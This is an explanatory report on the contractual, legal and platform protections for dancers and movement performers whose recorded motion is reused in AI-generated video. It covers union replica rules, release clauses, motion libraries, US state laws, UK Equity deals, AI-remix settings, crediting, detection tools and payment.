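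### Whether the payment will arrive

Companies have a financial reason to wait before paying. Paying at the time of the session costs 1.25S for certain, while waiting costs 1.35S only if the company uses the movement in another game. Waiting is cheaper on average unless the chance of reuse is above 1.25 ÷ 1.35, or about 93%. Few companies can be that sure about a game they haven't started, so most will probably wait.

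Once a company has decided to wait, the performer depends on it to notice, perhaps years later, that a dodge or a fall in a new game came from her session. The companies had told the union that they find this hard to track. The union said it would accept the payment only if companies could show that the union would be able to verify their use of performances. Under the final offer, the union can ask once a year for "reasonable information" about the payments a company made in the past twelve months. This would show which performers the company had paid, but not which ones it had missed. The union had objected to the twelve-month limit because games take much longer than that to make.

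Older recordings are a larger problem because the payment covers only work recorded from about 90 days after the companies received notice of ratification, or roughly October 2025. Brian Smith, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Parvini that companies can now generate many animations from their archives and no longer need new recordings for every game. If he is right, companies can use their pre-strike archives instead of hiring movement performers, without making this payment. Integration still applies to old excerpts, but its value to a movement performer depends on whether the company accepts that she gave a performance, a question the strike left open.

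## Advertising, freelance and motion-library contracts

Dancers and stunt performers also work in commercials, stock footage and capture sessions for small studios, often under a one-page release with no union involved. The union contract for commercials protects performers whose movement drives synthetic video better than the film and game agreements do, because some of its rules apply even when the performer can't be recognised.

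### The 2025 Commercials Contract

SAG-AFTRA negotiates this contract with the Joint Policy Committee, which represents advertisers and their agencies. The two sides reached a deal in April 2025 without a strike, and SAG-AFTRA (2025) reported that members approved it by 96.90% to 3.10%. The deal runs until 31 March 2028.

The contract defines a digital replica as a computer program made "in whole or in part" from a performer's "voice, image and/or performance" that can independently generate performances she never gave (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). The film and game agreements define a replica by the figure on screen, but this definition covers the software, and the performer doesn't have to be identifiable in the result. If an agency trained a movement model on one dancer's session and used it to generate a new routine, the model would seem to be her replica even if the dancing figure had a stranger's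 face.

Recognition may matter again because the replica rules apply only where the generated performance would make her a principal or extra performer in the commercial, and an agency could say that a person nobody sees is neither. Her best reply is that the contract has a pay rule for replicas in which the performer's face doesn't remain, which would be pointless if the replica rules didn't cover them.

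An agency must get the performer's consent before it creates a replica, and must make reasonable efforts to ask 48 hours ahead, or 24 if it hired her late. If it first asks on the day and she refuses, it can send her home with a day's pay. Before the agency uses the replica, she must also agree to a reasonably specific description of the use. In the contract's example, a performer agrees that her replica may float in a yogurt commercial to show how light the yogurt is. That description covers riding a magic carpet but not meditating on a mountain.

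A performer's advance consent to the use of a replica in future commercials covers only the same advertiser and product line, and production must start within the original commercial's maximum period of use, which is two years. After that, the agency must delete the replica and certify the deletion in writing, unless the performer agrees to let it keep the replica for up to another 24 months. A strike suspends the consent. The deletion rule covers the replica but doesn't mention the recordings used to make it.

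### What a replica costs

When a replica gives a performance that the performer would otherwise have given in person, she earns 1.5 times the session fee for each commercial, plus the usual fees for showing it. The agency can count one session fee towards those use fees. The rate sheet published by the advertising services company XR sets the session fee for an on-camera principal at $855.20 and 13 weeks on streaming platforms at $3,000. Stacy Marcus, the employers' chief negotiator, confirmed the dates for the new rates in Marcus (2026), *JPC Bulletin Regarding Year 2 Commercials Contracts Rate Sheets*: they apply to commercials produced between April 2026 and March 2027. Leaving aside the holding fees that keep a performer exclusive, the agency pays

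$$(1.5 \times 855.20) + 3{,}000 - 855.20 = \$3{,}427.60$$

If she had performed in person, the agency could have credited her whole session fee and paid $3,000, so the replica costs $427.60 more. A dancer in a group of three or more has a lower session fee, $626.10, and her replica costs $313.05 more. The extra cost is a modest deterrent for an agency that saves a day's studio hire and crew by using a replica.

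Performers are paid much less for movement alone. If a performer's face doesn't remain in the replica's output, the agency may downgrade her and pay only the session compensation set by the contract's downgrading rule. She would probably lose the use fee, which is most of the money in the example. Similarly, under the editing rules, a performer whose face no longer appears in a shorter version of a commercial gets nothing for that version. A dancer whose movement is used under another face may therefore be entitled to very little pay, even if she has the right to refuse.

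### Whether motion transfer needs consent

As under the game agreement, ordinary motion transfer probably doesn't involve a replica, because the tool reproduces a dance the performer actually performed. The tool also doesn't work independently, since it needs the clip.

The contract also opens with an exemption that lets agencies keep using the digital technologies they have "historically used" to replicate or alter a performance, including "motion capture processing", and later versions of the same technologies. DLA Piper's *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025), written by the firm that led the employers' negotiations, confirms that these technologies may include AI components.

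How far the exemption goes depends on what counts as historical. Agencies were animating cartoon bears from captured movement long before generative AI, so that use looks safe. Replacing a filmed dancer with a photorealistic stranger is harder to call historical. The Joint Policy Committee's *Joint Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Regarding the 2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts* (2025), which the union and the employers wrote together, supports the dancer's case. It exempts editing tools with AI components as long as they don't generate new performances or modify physical traits such as eye or skin colour. The contract requires consent to give the yogurt performer different eyes, though not a different shirt. It would be strange if replacing her whole body didn't require consent too. An agency could still reply that the yogurt example concerns a replica and that motion transfer doesn't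 create one.

### Using a recording as a prompt

The rules on synthetic performers contain the clause that best fits motion transfer. An agency that creates a synthetic performer by putting a real performer's name, or "any image, photograph, or recording of the Performer", into the prompt of a generative AI system must get her consent and negotiate a payment of at least the session fee. A driving video is a recording of a performer, and the clause is written for cases where nobody will recognise her in the result. It comes closer than anything in the film and game agreements to giving a driving performer, as such, a right to be asked and paid.

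As in the film agreement, a synthetic performer must look human and have no human voice, so the clause doesn't cover a dancing bear, or a dancing woman who speaks with an actor's voice. The contract also doesn't define a prompt, so an agency could extract a pose sequence from a recording of the dancer, give the generator only the stick figure, and say that no recording of the dancer went into the prompt, although the result would be much the same.

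It's also unclear who counts as a performer. The contract applies the word to principals and extras in commercials, which may leave out someone who posted a dance online and has never worked on a commercial. Auditions are a borderline case, because the agency may never hire the dancer. The contract limits dancers' self-taped auditions to a solo of at most four eight-beat counts in a space eight feet square, with choreography the producer supplies. Those rules protect dancers from unpaid work, but a tape that follows them is also a nearly ideal driving video.

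The minimum payment has an odd effect as well. If an agency generates a synthetic performer without using anyone's name or recording, it pays 1.5 session fees to the union's benefit plans. It also pays the plans the contributions that would have been due on a human performer's session and use fees. At the full contribution rate of 23.5%, the cost for the streaming commercial above would be

$$1{,}282.80 + 0.235 \times (1{,}282.80 + 3{,}000) \approx \$2{,}289$$

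Using a particular dancer's recording could cost as little as $855.20, plus any contributions on that fee. At the minimum rates, this is cheaper than generating movement that doesn't copy a particular person. The dancer can refuse or ask for a higher fee, and her value to the agency may be a good reason for it to agree.

### Training and the consent form

The contract also forbids agencies to train generative AI on "the results and proceeds" of performers' work, or let anyone else do so, without the union's consent. The ban covers movement whether or not anyone can recognise it, and it includes recordings made before the contract. Only the union can give this consent, as SAG-AFTRA told members in *2025 Commercials Contracts* (2025), so a dancer can't veto training that the union approves. An agency stops being responsible for a commercial once it transfers the rights to another company.

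Agencies record a performer's consent on a standard form, the Digital Replica Rider. The Joint Policy Committee's *Agreements and Waivers* dates the form's publication to 18 November 2025, more than seven months after the contract took effect. Until then agencies had to write their own. On the form that SAG-AFTRA (2026) publishes, the agency marks whether it will scan the performer or use existing footage, and describes each intended use in a table. The performer can refuse by amending the wording or not signing. Once the form is signed, the agency may use the replica "solely as explicitly set forth" in it or in a later written agreement.

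If the agency leaves the table blank, it can still use the replica for the historical practices, which include motion capture processing, but for nothing else.

### A standard release, clause by clause

A dancer who takes a non-union job and signs a release loses most of these protections. One widely signed example is the model release that Getty Images long used for stock photographs and footage. It gives the photographer or filmmaker all rights in everything they record at the shoot. They can alter the material, combine it with other material, use it in media not yet invented, and license it to others for almost any purpose except pornography and defamation. The model gives up any further payment, permanently and worldwide.

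Contracts for capture sessions tend to put the same terms in film-industry language, such as "all results and proceeds" and "media now known or hereafter devised". The table lists the usual clauses with suggested narrower versions.

| Usual clause | What it allows with her movement | Narrower wording |
|---|---|---|
| The producer owns all results of the session | Keeping every take and any pose sequence extracted from it | "Producer owns the finished film. It may use the recorded movement only to make that film." |
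| Use in all media now known or hereafter devised | Showing the result anywhere, including on services that don't exist yet | "In the film and its trailers, on any platform" |
| Right to edit, alter and modify | Transferring her movement to any other body | "Producer may clean up the movement and fit it to the character named above, and to no other" |
| Right to assign and license to others | Selling the movement to a library, a toolmaker or an AI developer | "Producer may share the movement only with contractors working on the film" |
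| The fee is payment in full | All of the above, for nothing more | "The fee covers the film. Each further use requires written consent and a fee of [amount]." |

The right to modify permits motion transfer, because putting a dance on another body alters the recording. Ownership of the results lets the producer keep the material long enough to do this, and the right to license lets third parties do it too. The fee clause makes the arrangement a buyout.

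The clause about future media matters less than the others, though it sounds the most threatening, because it concerns where people can see the work. A dancer could argue that a motion-transfer tool is a way of making something new, not a medium. That argument is risky, because US courts have often read broad wording broadly. In 1998 a federal appeals court in New York held that Disney's 1939 licence to record Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* for a film "in any manner, medium or form" covered home video. Ten years earlier, the Ninth Circuit had refused to extend a television licence to videocassettes, but that licence was much narrower.

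In the US, performers have few rights beyond those in their contracts, so whoever owns the footage can usually alter it unless the contract forbids it. Deleting the modification clause therefore wouldn't be enough. A contract that doesn't mention modification protects a performer more in the UK, where she keeps her performers' rights unless she signs them away.

A careful release would also define what it restricts as "recorded movement", including video, capture data, pose sequences and anything a person or program derives from them, "whether or not the performer is recognisable". This term is better than "likeness", which fails here for the same reason as in the replica laws. The release could separately prohibit AI training, and require the producer to record which performer supplied each file and delete the files on a set date. Producers would have little basis for calling deletion unworkable,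 since the advertising contract already requires it.

The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Importance Of Digital Replica Consents Under The SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract* (2026) suggests that advertisers also use a form based on the Rider for non-union jobs. This would improve on a standard release because the producer would have to describe each use of a replica. A movement performer would still have to add a sentence about motion transfer, since the Rider restricts only replicas.

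Producers have a fair objection to the narrow version. A small studio may not know which characters it will need next year, and finding a dancer again for every new walk cycle would cost more than the walk is worth. A fixed price for each later production would mostly solve this without a new negotiation, much as game companies now pay a set percentage of scale for reuse. The harder problem is that a dancer who asks for changes to a one-day contract may lose the job to one who doesn't.

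### Libraries of recorded movement

Motion libraries sell or give away recorded movement that users can fit to their own characters. Adobe's Mixamo, one of the best known, offers animations captured from professional performers. Anyone with an Adobe account can use them for free, without royalties, in personal and commercial projects. A user picks a dance, uploads a character and downloads the character dancing. These libraries are meant for transferring movement to other bodies, so recording for one is a poor fit for a performer who objects to their movement appearing on an unknown body.

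Carnegie Mellon University's motion capture database, an older collection of about 2,600 recordings, is popular with researchers. Anyone may use the data, including in products they sell, but no one may resell the data itself. The university asks researchers who publish results to acknowledge the database and the government grant that paid for it. The site identifies the performers, including the modern dancers, only by number.

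For the user, a motion library is a much safer source than a stranger's clip, because it grants a clear licence and presumably obtained releases from its performers. The performer may gain nothing from this. If the library bought her work outright, she earns the same however many users download her dance.

Paying performers by use would be easier for a library than for a game company, because a library has a separate file for each animation and can count downloads. A performer with any bargaining power could reasonably ask for a share of sales. A free library has no sales to share, so it would have to fund the payments another way.

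### Being paid to move for AI training

Some AI developers have paid for footage of people moving, whereas *OmniDance* used scraped dance videos. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that Adobe was offering its network of photographers and artists $120 for a set of more than 100 short clips of people doing things such as walking, expressing emotions and handling objects. The pay averaged about $2.62 per minute of footage, or about 44 cents for a ten-second dance, and could reach about $7.25 per minute.

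Adobe was paying the person who submitted the footage, who might not be the person in it. Stock agencies generally require a model release only when the subject is recognisable, so someone whose legs were filmed walking might not have signed one. A dancer whose friend films her for such a project should agree with the friend on how to split the money, because the developer has no reason to settle it for them.

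Other companies directly pay the people whose movements they record. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Meta, through the data company Appen, was recruiting adults at $50 an hour to perform facial expressions and gestures and make small talk in front of cameras and sensors, as training data for virtual avatars. An on-camera principal in a union commercial earns about $107 an hour over an eight-hour session, before any use fees. The Meta work needs no audition or special skill. However, union performers are paid again when a commercial keeps running, while people who sell training data are normally paid once, even though the model trained on it may be used for years.

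This arrangement still gets clearer consent than any other that AI developers have tried, because the performer knows that a machine will learn from her movement and she can turn the job down. A fair price is much harder to determine, since nobody can trace a generated step to her afterwards.

### Laws against vague replica clauses

California and New York limit what an employer can get a performer to sign away. California's Assembly Bill 2602 added a section to the state's labour code, and New York has a similar rule on contracts. According to the California Assembly's analysis, SAG-AFTRA and the California Labor Federation sponsored the bill to ensure that performers understood the stakes before transferring rights over their digital likenesses.

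Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, a clause is unenforceable only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It lets the employer use a digital replica of someone's voice or likeness in place of work she would otherwise have done in person.
2. It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A missing description doesn't matter if the uses fit the rest of the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording.
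3. She had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the terms stated clearly in a signed document, nor a union whose agreement expressly addresses replicas.

The rule applies to new performances fixed on or after 1 January 2025, even if the performer signed the contract years earlier. It removes the clause about replicas only for those performances and leaves the rest of the contract in force. It doesn't set a fee.

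A dancer without a lawyer or a union might sign a standard release that lets the studio make "any digital version" of her work, with no further description. If the studio relies on this clause to put a lifelike copy of her in a second video instead of hiring her again, the clause is very probably unenforceable. If the studio transfers her recorded dance to an invented woman, the law doesn't protect the dancer. California's definition of a replica, like the one in the NO FAKES bill, requires a "readily identifiable" voice or visual likeness, and the invented woman isn't identifiable as the dancer. The studio can also argue that the transfer didn't replace any work, because she had already performed the dance.

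The New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025) is worded slightly more broadly, since it refers to "likeness" without "visual". But it requires the replica to resemble the person so closely that a layperson couldn't readily tell it from the real person. A video of a different woman making the dancer's exact movements wouldn't meet that test, so neither law covers movement without likeness. The same vague clause could therefore be void for a new video that shows the dancer's face but valid for one that uses only her movement.

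The lawyers' alliance noted that these laws do not explicitly exempt motion capture processing, as the advertising contract does. This makes little difference to a mover, because the definitions already exclude her.

### Equity's agreements in the UK

The British union Equity reached a deal on AI in November 2026 with Pact, the trade body for independent film and television producers. Equity called it the first collective AI protection for performers in UK film and television, according to C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026). The union had put pressure on producers with an indicative ballot in December 2025, in which about 99% of voters said they would refuse to let productions scan them until they had adequate protection.

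The main change is to consent. Contracts will make clear that a producer may use an actor's digital replica for one specific project, and will no longer rely on "blanket consent", according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026). The three-year offer would also raise specified minimum fees on films with budgets above £50 million by 24.1%, with 17% in the first year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). Nearly 8,000 members could vote on the offer until 30 November, and Equity recommended accepting it.

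Equity members in Wales voted for a separate agreement on pay and AI with producers who make programmes for the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C, according to Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI*.

Project-by-project consent would be valuable to a capture performer because her recordings can easily outlast the production. Whether the Pact deal gives her that depends on how the contracts define a replica. If the definition requires a recognisable actor, she will be in much the same position as an American performer in a capture suit. She could fall back on her performers' rights only if she had kept them, but a standard release usually requires her to sign them over.

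## Credit, permission and payment on video platforms

Many performers whose movement drives synthetic video never see a release form. The only contract they accept is the terms of service of the platform where they post their clips. Suppose a dancer in Atlanta makes up a 15-second routine and publicly posts a clip of herself performing it on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. A stranger then uses the clip as a driving video, the source of movement for a synthetic video, and uploads the result. Between the two uploads, someone could ask her permission, notify her, credit her or pay her. Any of these can happen without the others, so a platform can credit her automatically without having asked her.

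### What she agrees to when she posts

*TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations* (Duong and Naidu, 2026) reports that TikTok's American users have had their own version of the terms since January 2026, when a new joint venture took over the US service. A dancer who posts a clip gives TikTok an irrevocable, royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others, according to *Content License Including AI Training*, an entry on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The passage quoted there allows TikTok to make derivative works from her clip and to use it for "training, testing, and improving our machine learning models". TikTok can therefore train a video model on her dancing without asking her again or paying her.

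The licence is "subject to your Platform settings" and covers TikTok, its service providers and its business partners, so a stranger who downloads the clip and feeds it to a motion-transfer tool can't rely on it. The account holder grants the licence. If a friend had filmed the dancer and posted the clip, TikTok would have the friend's agreement without anyone having asked her.

Outside AI companies may train on a performer's YouTube videos only if she turns on a setting that is off by default, according to YouTube's *Your content & third-party training*. But other YouTube users can remix her Shorts (the platform's short vertical videos) unless she prevents it.

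### Reuse settings and AI remixing

All three platforms tried AI remixing in 2026 and turned it on by default. TikTok already had a setting for each video called "Allow reuse of content", which covers placing a clip beside a new one, cutting it into a new one, or adding it to a story. It then added a second setting, "Allow AI to remix content", for a feature that made AI memes out of people's videos. To turn it off, users had to open the privacy settings of every video they had posted, according to Dave's Computer Tips. TikTok paused the test in April after creators objected, according to ContentGrip's *TikTok pulls AI remix setting after creator backlash*.

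In July, Meta's Muse Image tool let anyone type the username of a public Instagram account and generate new pictures from that person's posts and reels. A CNET reporter took less than a minute to put a colleague's face on a pirate, and the colleague didn't know until the reporter told her, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*. Users could opt out in the app's settings under "Sharing and reuse", which had separate switches for posts and reels, according to MacRumors' *Stop Others Using Your Instagram Photos in AI Prompts*. Opting out didn't delete pictures that people had already made, as Engadget's *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures* noted.

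Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta removes Instagram’s AI remix option* that Meta disabled the feature two days after launch. In *Meta Removes Latest AI Integration On Instagram Following SAG-AFTRA Backlash*, Kotzer (2026) credits the removal to pressure from the performers' union. Neither the TikTok feature nor the Instagram one copied movement. Performers and creators got both withdrawn quickly, but only because the settings were visible and the results showed recognisable people. A dancer would find it harder to notice that their movement had been used to animate a cartoon bear, and even harder to start a backlash.

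YouTube kept its version, which lets users take up to five seconds of a Short and have AI continue the scene, except in the EU and the UK, according to YouTube's help pages. Since May, users can also restyle a Short or insert themselves beside its creator with Google's Gemini Omni model, according to *All the YouTube news from Google I/O 2026* (YouTube, 2026). YouTube doesn't describe this as motion transfer, but a remix that replaced the dancer with a new figure and kept her moves would amount to replacement mode.

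YouTube's remix terms are better for a performer than Instagram's were. Each remix links back to her video, and YouTube sends her a summary notification when people remix her work, at most once a day and three times a week. If she opts out later, YouTube deletes existing video remixes and blocks new ones.

To opt her existing Shorts out of AI remixing, a dancer has to open YouTube Studio on a computer, select the videos, click "Edit", find "Shorts remixing" and choose to allow only audio remixing. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the phone app doesn't offer the setting and there is no switch for the whole account, so she has to repeat the choice for every new upload. PPC Land reports that opting out of AI remixing also removes the ordinary remix options, so fans could no longer post a video of themselves dancing next to her, which she may want from a dance challenge.

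Donatas Smailys, who runs a creator marketing company, told Digiday in *YouTube’s AI remix push exposes a looming reckoning for the creator economy* that if creators have to opt out, "that's not consent". The opt-out setting is hard to find, so a creator's silence is weak evidence of agreement. Allowing remixes by default makes sense for dance challenges, because a dancer who posts one has already invited fans to dance along. It makes less sense for AI remixing, which didn't exist when many of these dancers posted their clips.

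### What the tools ask about a driving video

A user who wants close motion transfer will probably save the clip and upload it to a dedicated tool outside the platform. The terms of commercial tools such as Kling and Runway require users to promise that they have the necessary rights in whatever they upload. Such terms usually also require the user to cover the company's costs if somebody sues over the upload.

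The promise protects the company more than the dancer, because it covers only rights that the law recognises. She filmed this clip herself, so she owns the copyright in the footage, and a user who uploads it without permission has probably broken the promise unless the upload counts as fair use. Suppose instead that a friend filmed her doing a social dance and gave the user the file. In most US states, the user would then infringe none of her rights as long as nobody could recognise her in the result, so he could honestly make the promise without asking her.

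No one appears to check whether the user's promise is true. Companies screen uploads for material such as sexual images of children and, in some cases, famous faces or characters, but this screening can't detect whether an unknown dancer agreed. The dancer isn't a party to the contract between the user and the toolmaker, so she normally can't enforce it. She can complain to the company, which can close the user's account, but only if she finds the video and works out which tool made it.

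A partial check on permission would be feasible. YouTube already asks people who want to use its face-matching service for an identity document and a short video of their face. A toolmaker could compare the user's face with the one in the driving video and ask for a signed release only if they don't match. Studios that hire performers should have releases anyway. Users could get round the check by blurring the performer's face, and it would not cover free models such as *Wan-Animate*, which people can run on their own computers without any company seeing the clip.

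### Credit, and who got it for the Renegade

Jalaiah Harmon first posted the Renegade, a dance to K Camp's song "Lottery", in September 2019, on the video app Funimate and then on Instagram. Another user took the dance to TikTok in October and changed some of the ending. Charli D'Amelio, who was becoming the most followed person on the app, performed it without naming Harmon, and many viewers believed it was hers, according to Lindsey Gamble's *TikTok Shares Tips For How Creators Can Properly Attribute The Originators*. Harmon asked for credit in the comments for months and got little response.

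Jalaiah Harmon was widely credited for the Renegade dance only after Taylor Lorenz of *The New York Times* identified her as its creator in February 2020. Within days, Harmon was performing at the NBA All-Star weekend with Charli D'Amelio and Addison Rae. This is fairly good evidence that credit has a cash value in dance even when nobody pays for the dance itself, because the invitations went to whoever the public thought had made it. But this is a single, famous case, and a dancer whose routine gets 5,000 copies instead of millions may gain nothing from being named.

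TikTok responded slowly. In February 2022 it added a "Crediting Creators" section to its site for creators, with advice on tracing where a trend began, according to Fast Company Middle East. That May, Chikumbu (2022), then TikTok's US director of creator community, announced a feature for tagging another video in the description. Engadget's *TikTok nudges users to credit the videos that inspired their posts* connected the feature with the previous year's strike by Black creators. After editing a video, the user taps an icon and picks the clip to credit from videos they have liked, saved or posted, or from those that use the same sound. Search Engine Journal reported that TikTok also planned pop-ups encouraging users to credit others.

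TikTok's credit button might not have helped Jalaiah Harmon much, because it links to TikTok videos and she had posted her Renegade dance elsewhere. The button also depends on users knowing whom to credit, and most people learn a popular dance from someone who learned it from someone else. But users of a motion-transfer tool have to choose a driving video, so they know which clip they copied and usually whose account it came from.

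In *You Made This?*, Kaye, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) measured how often TikTok misattributes sound, using a music-recognition service to identify the song in each of 999 videos collected in January 2020. When someone reuses a clip's audio, TikTok automatically names the previous uploader as its creator, whether or not that person made it. The researchers concluded that this system "frequently obscures or misattributes" the source. No one appears to have done an equivalent count for dances, which would be harder because no comparable service exists to identify the steps.

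Kaye and colleagues also discuss a 2011 study of Scratch, a website where young people share and remix games and animations. Scratch automatically named the original author of a remix, but users cared much more about credit that another person chose to give. YouTube's automatic links may therefore satisfy dancers less than a sentence of thanks would. The links have the advantage of always being there, but Digiday points out that viewers won't necessarily follow them.

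An automatic credit can also harm a dancer. If a user remixed the dancer's clip into something grotesque, viewers could see from the credit link whose dancing it was. So credit can't replace consent, and some dancers who refuse a use would prefer to go unnamed.

### Finding and removing a copy

Lindsey Gamble suggested that TikTok let creators submit their original dances and automatically tag later videos back to them. That would require software that recognises a dance, but the tools platforms have released detect other things.

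Instagram's "content protection" tool searches continuously for copies of the reels a creator has enrolled. When it finds one, the creator can block it, add an "original by" label with a link, leave it up and track its performance, or waive her claim. In November 2026 Meta said it would extend the search to AI-generated videos that reuse a creator's original audio with new visuals, starting with a small group of creators, according to Technopolis News' *Instagram extends its anti-repost tool to AI-altered videos* (2026).

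This could catch the stranger if he animates a bear with the Atlanta dancer's routine and leaves her sound in place, but only if the audio is her own. If she danced to a hit song, as most people do, the recording belongs to somebody else and thousands of other videos use it. She could make the soundtrack hers by talking or counting over the music, but he could replace it in seconds. Meta's description doesn't mention matching movement.

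YouTube's likeness detection scans each new video once and checks it only for the faces of people who have enrolled, according to YouTube's help page on the feature. Any creator aged 18 or over has been eligible since May 2026. An enrolled creator who finds an altered video of herself can ask YouTube to remove it, and YouTube considers factors such as whether it is parody. If the match is her real footage on somebody else's channel, she has to make a copyright claim instead.

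YouTube added voice to its likeness detection in September to make matches more accurate, according to Macdonald (2026) in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*. On 4 December it began extending the search to AI imitations of singers, according to Diab (2026) in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*.

TikTok announced its own likeness detection in November 2026. It is for politicians and accounts with many followers, according to CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). Users verify their identity through an outside service and then receive notifications (Kitson, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, 2026). Libertad Digital's *TikTok lanza una herramienta abierta para detectar contenidos creados con inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes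 the notifications as protection for creators' faces.

A motion-transfer video combines the target's face with the performer's movements. If Elon Musk had enrolled in YouTube's tool, it could alert him to a copy of "Storm" with his face in it. It would not alert the young man whose arm movements appear in the copy, even if he had enrolled too.

A platform could plausibly extract a pose sequence from each upload and compare it with enrolled dances, much as it now compares soundtracks. But a popular dance has thousands of honest performers whose movements also resemble the original. Exact timing would help to separate them from synthetic copies. TikTok already runs systems that find videos similar to ones it has removed, but its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes their purpose as catching content that breaks its rules. The report also lists "unoriginal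 content" among the things TikTok may keep out of its main feed. That could limit how far a synthetic copy spreads, if TikTok's software or moderators recognised it as a copy.

If the platform's matching system doesn't flag a video, the dancer has to find it herself and send a copyright notice. In the US, she can do this without registering her work. But if the user formally disputes the notice, the platform normally restores the video after 10 to 14 business days unless she has sued, and she can't sue until the Copyright Office has made a decision on registration. A notice based on the choreography will also fail if the routine is too simple to protect. Even a successful notice only gets the video removed, without any payment to her.

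### What provenance labels record

Provenance labels could in principle show viewers and the dancer where the movement came from. The main standard is Content Credentials, developed by the industry group Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software that follows it attaches signed information about how a file was made. This information can include "ingredients", the other files used to make the new one, so a motion-transfer tool could list the driving video.

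In its filing, TikTok describes using Content Credentials to identify and label AI-generated content from other platforms. Viewers learn that a video is AI-generated, but not whose dance it contains. Anyone can upload a video to TikTok's newer public checker, even without an account, but it looks only for the watermark of TikTok's own AI tools (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*). A video made with Kling wouldn't carry that watermark.

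YouTube's Omni remixes do more to identify the source video, because the user picks it inside YouTube. Each remix carries a watermark, identifying metadata and a link to the original Short. If the user instead saves the dancer's clip and uploads it to another tool, the file carries no record of its origin unless someone attached Content Credentials to it first, and screen recording would normally remove those.

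Even a complete record would not always lead to the performer, because an ingredient list identifies a file, and the file leads to whoever posted it. The Atlanta dancer posted her own video, but a clip of "Storm" would lead to the filmmakers.

### Who pays

The table compares what a dancer gets under the main ways in which others reuse her clip.

| Reuse of her clip | Does anyone ask her? | Does anyone tell her? | Credit | Pay |
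|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok trains its models on it | Only through the terms of service | No | No | No |
| A YouTube user remixes it with AI | No, but she can opt out | Yes, in summary | Automatic link | No |
| Instagram finds a copy | Afterwards, when she chooses what happens to it | Yes | Label, if she wants one | No |
| A stranger uses a separate motion-transfer tool | No | No | Only if he adds it | No |
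| A game company licenses the dance | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |

Musicians are in a much better position than dancers. YouTube's Content ID system, which is almost 20 years old, finds copyrighted recordings in other people's videos and lets the owners collect advertising money from them. The December changes also exclude fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts, so that more money goes to human artists. Dancers have no equivalent. Instagram's four options for dealing with a copy don't include taking a share of what it earns, although Meta already counts the views needed to calculate such a payment.

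Epic Games, the company Hanagami sued, has shown that companies can pay for short dances. After the first *Fortnite* lawsuits, it began selling emotes based on dances by named online creators, including Haley Sharpe's routine to Doja Cat's "Say So". The creator agrees beforehand and gets a fee and some publicity.

Epic doesn't appear to publish the fees it pays creators. The only available figure is the price to players, about five dollars for an emote like the one Hanagami complained of. If a creator received a hypothetical 2% of that, 100,000 sales would earn her $10,000, but a flat fee is at least as likely. Without published rates, a dancer offered $1,000 can't tell whether that is generous, since the known rates for training footage and union commercials are for different uses.

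Contests are a cheaper way for a company to get dances. In 2018 Epic invited fans to submit dances for possible use in *Fortnite*. A boy whom fans called Orange Shirt Kid didn't win, but players campaigned for his dance and Epic added it as "Orange Justice". His mother sued early in 2019, and the case ended without a ruling. He had submitted the dance hoping to see it in the game, so the dispute was mainly about pay.

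In 2021 JaQuel Knight, who co-choreographed Beyoncé's "Single Ladies", worked with the electronics company Logitech to help a group of creators of colour seek copyright registration for their viral dances. The group included Keara Wilson, who made up the dance to Megan Thee Stallion's "Savage". An application costs $45 to $65, far less than a lawsuit, and a buyer is more likely to seek a licence from someone who has a registration. However, many popular routines are too simple to register.
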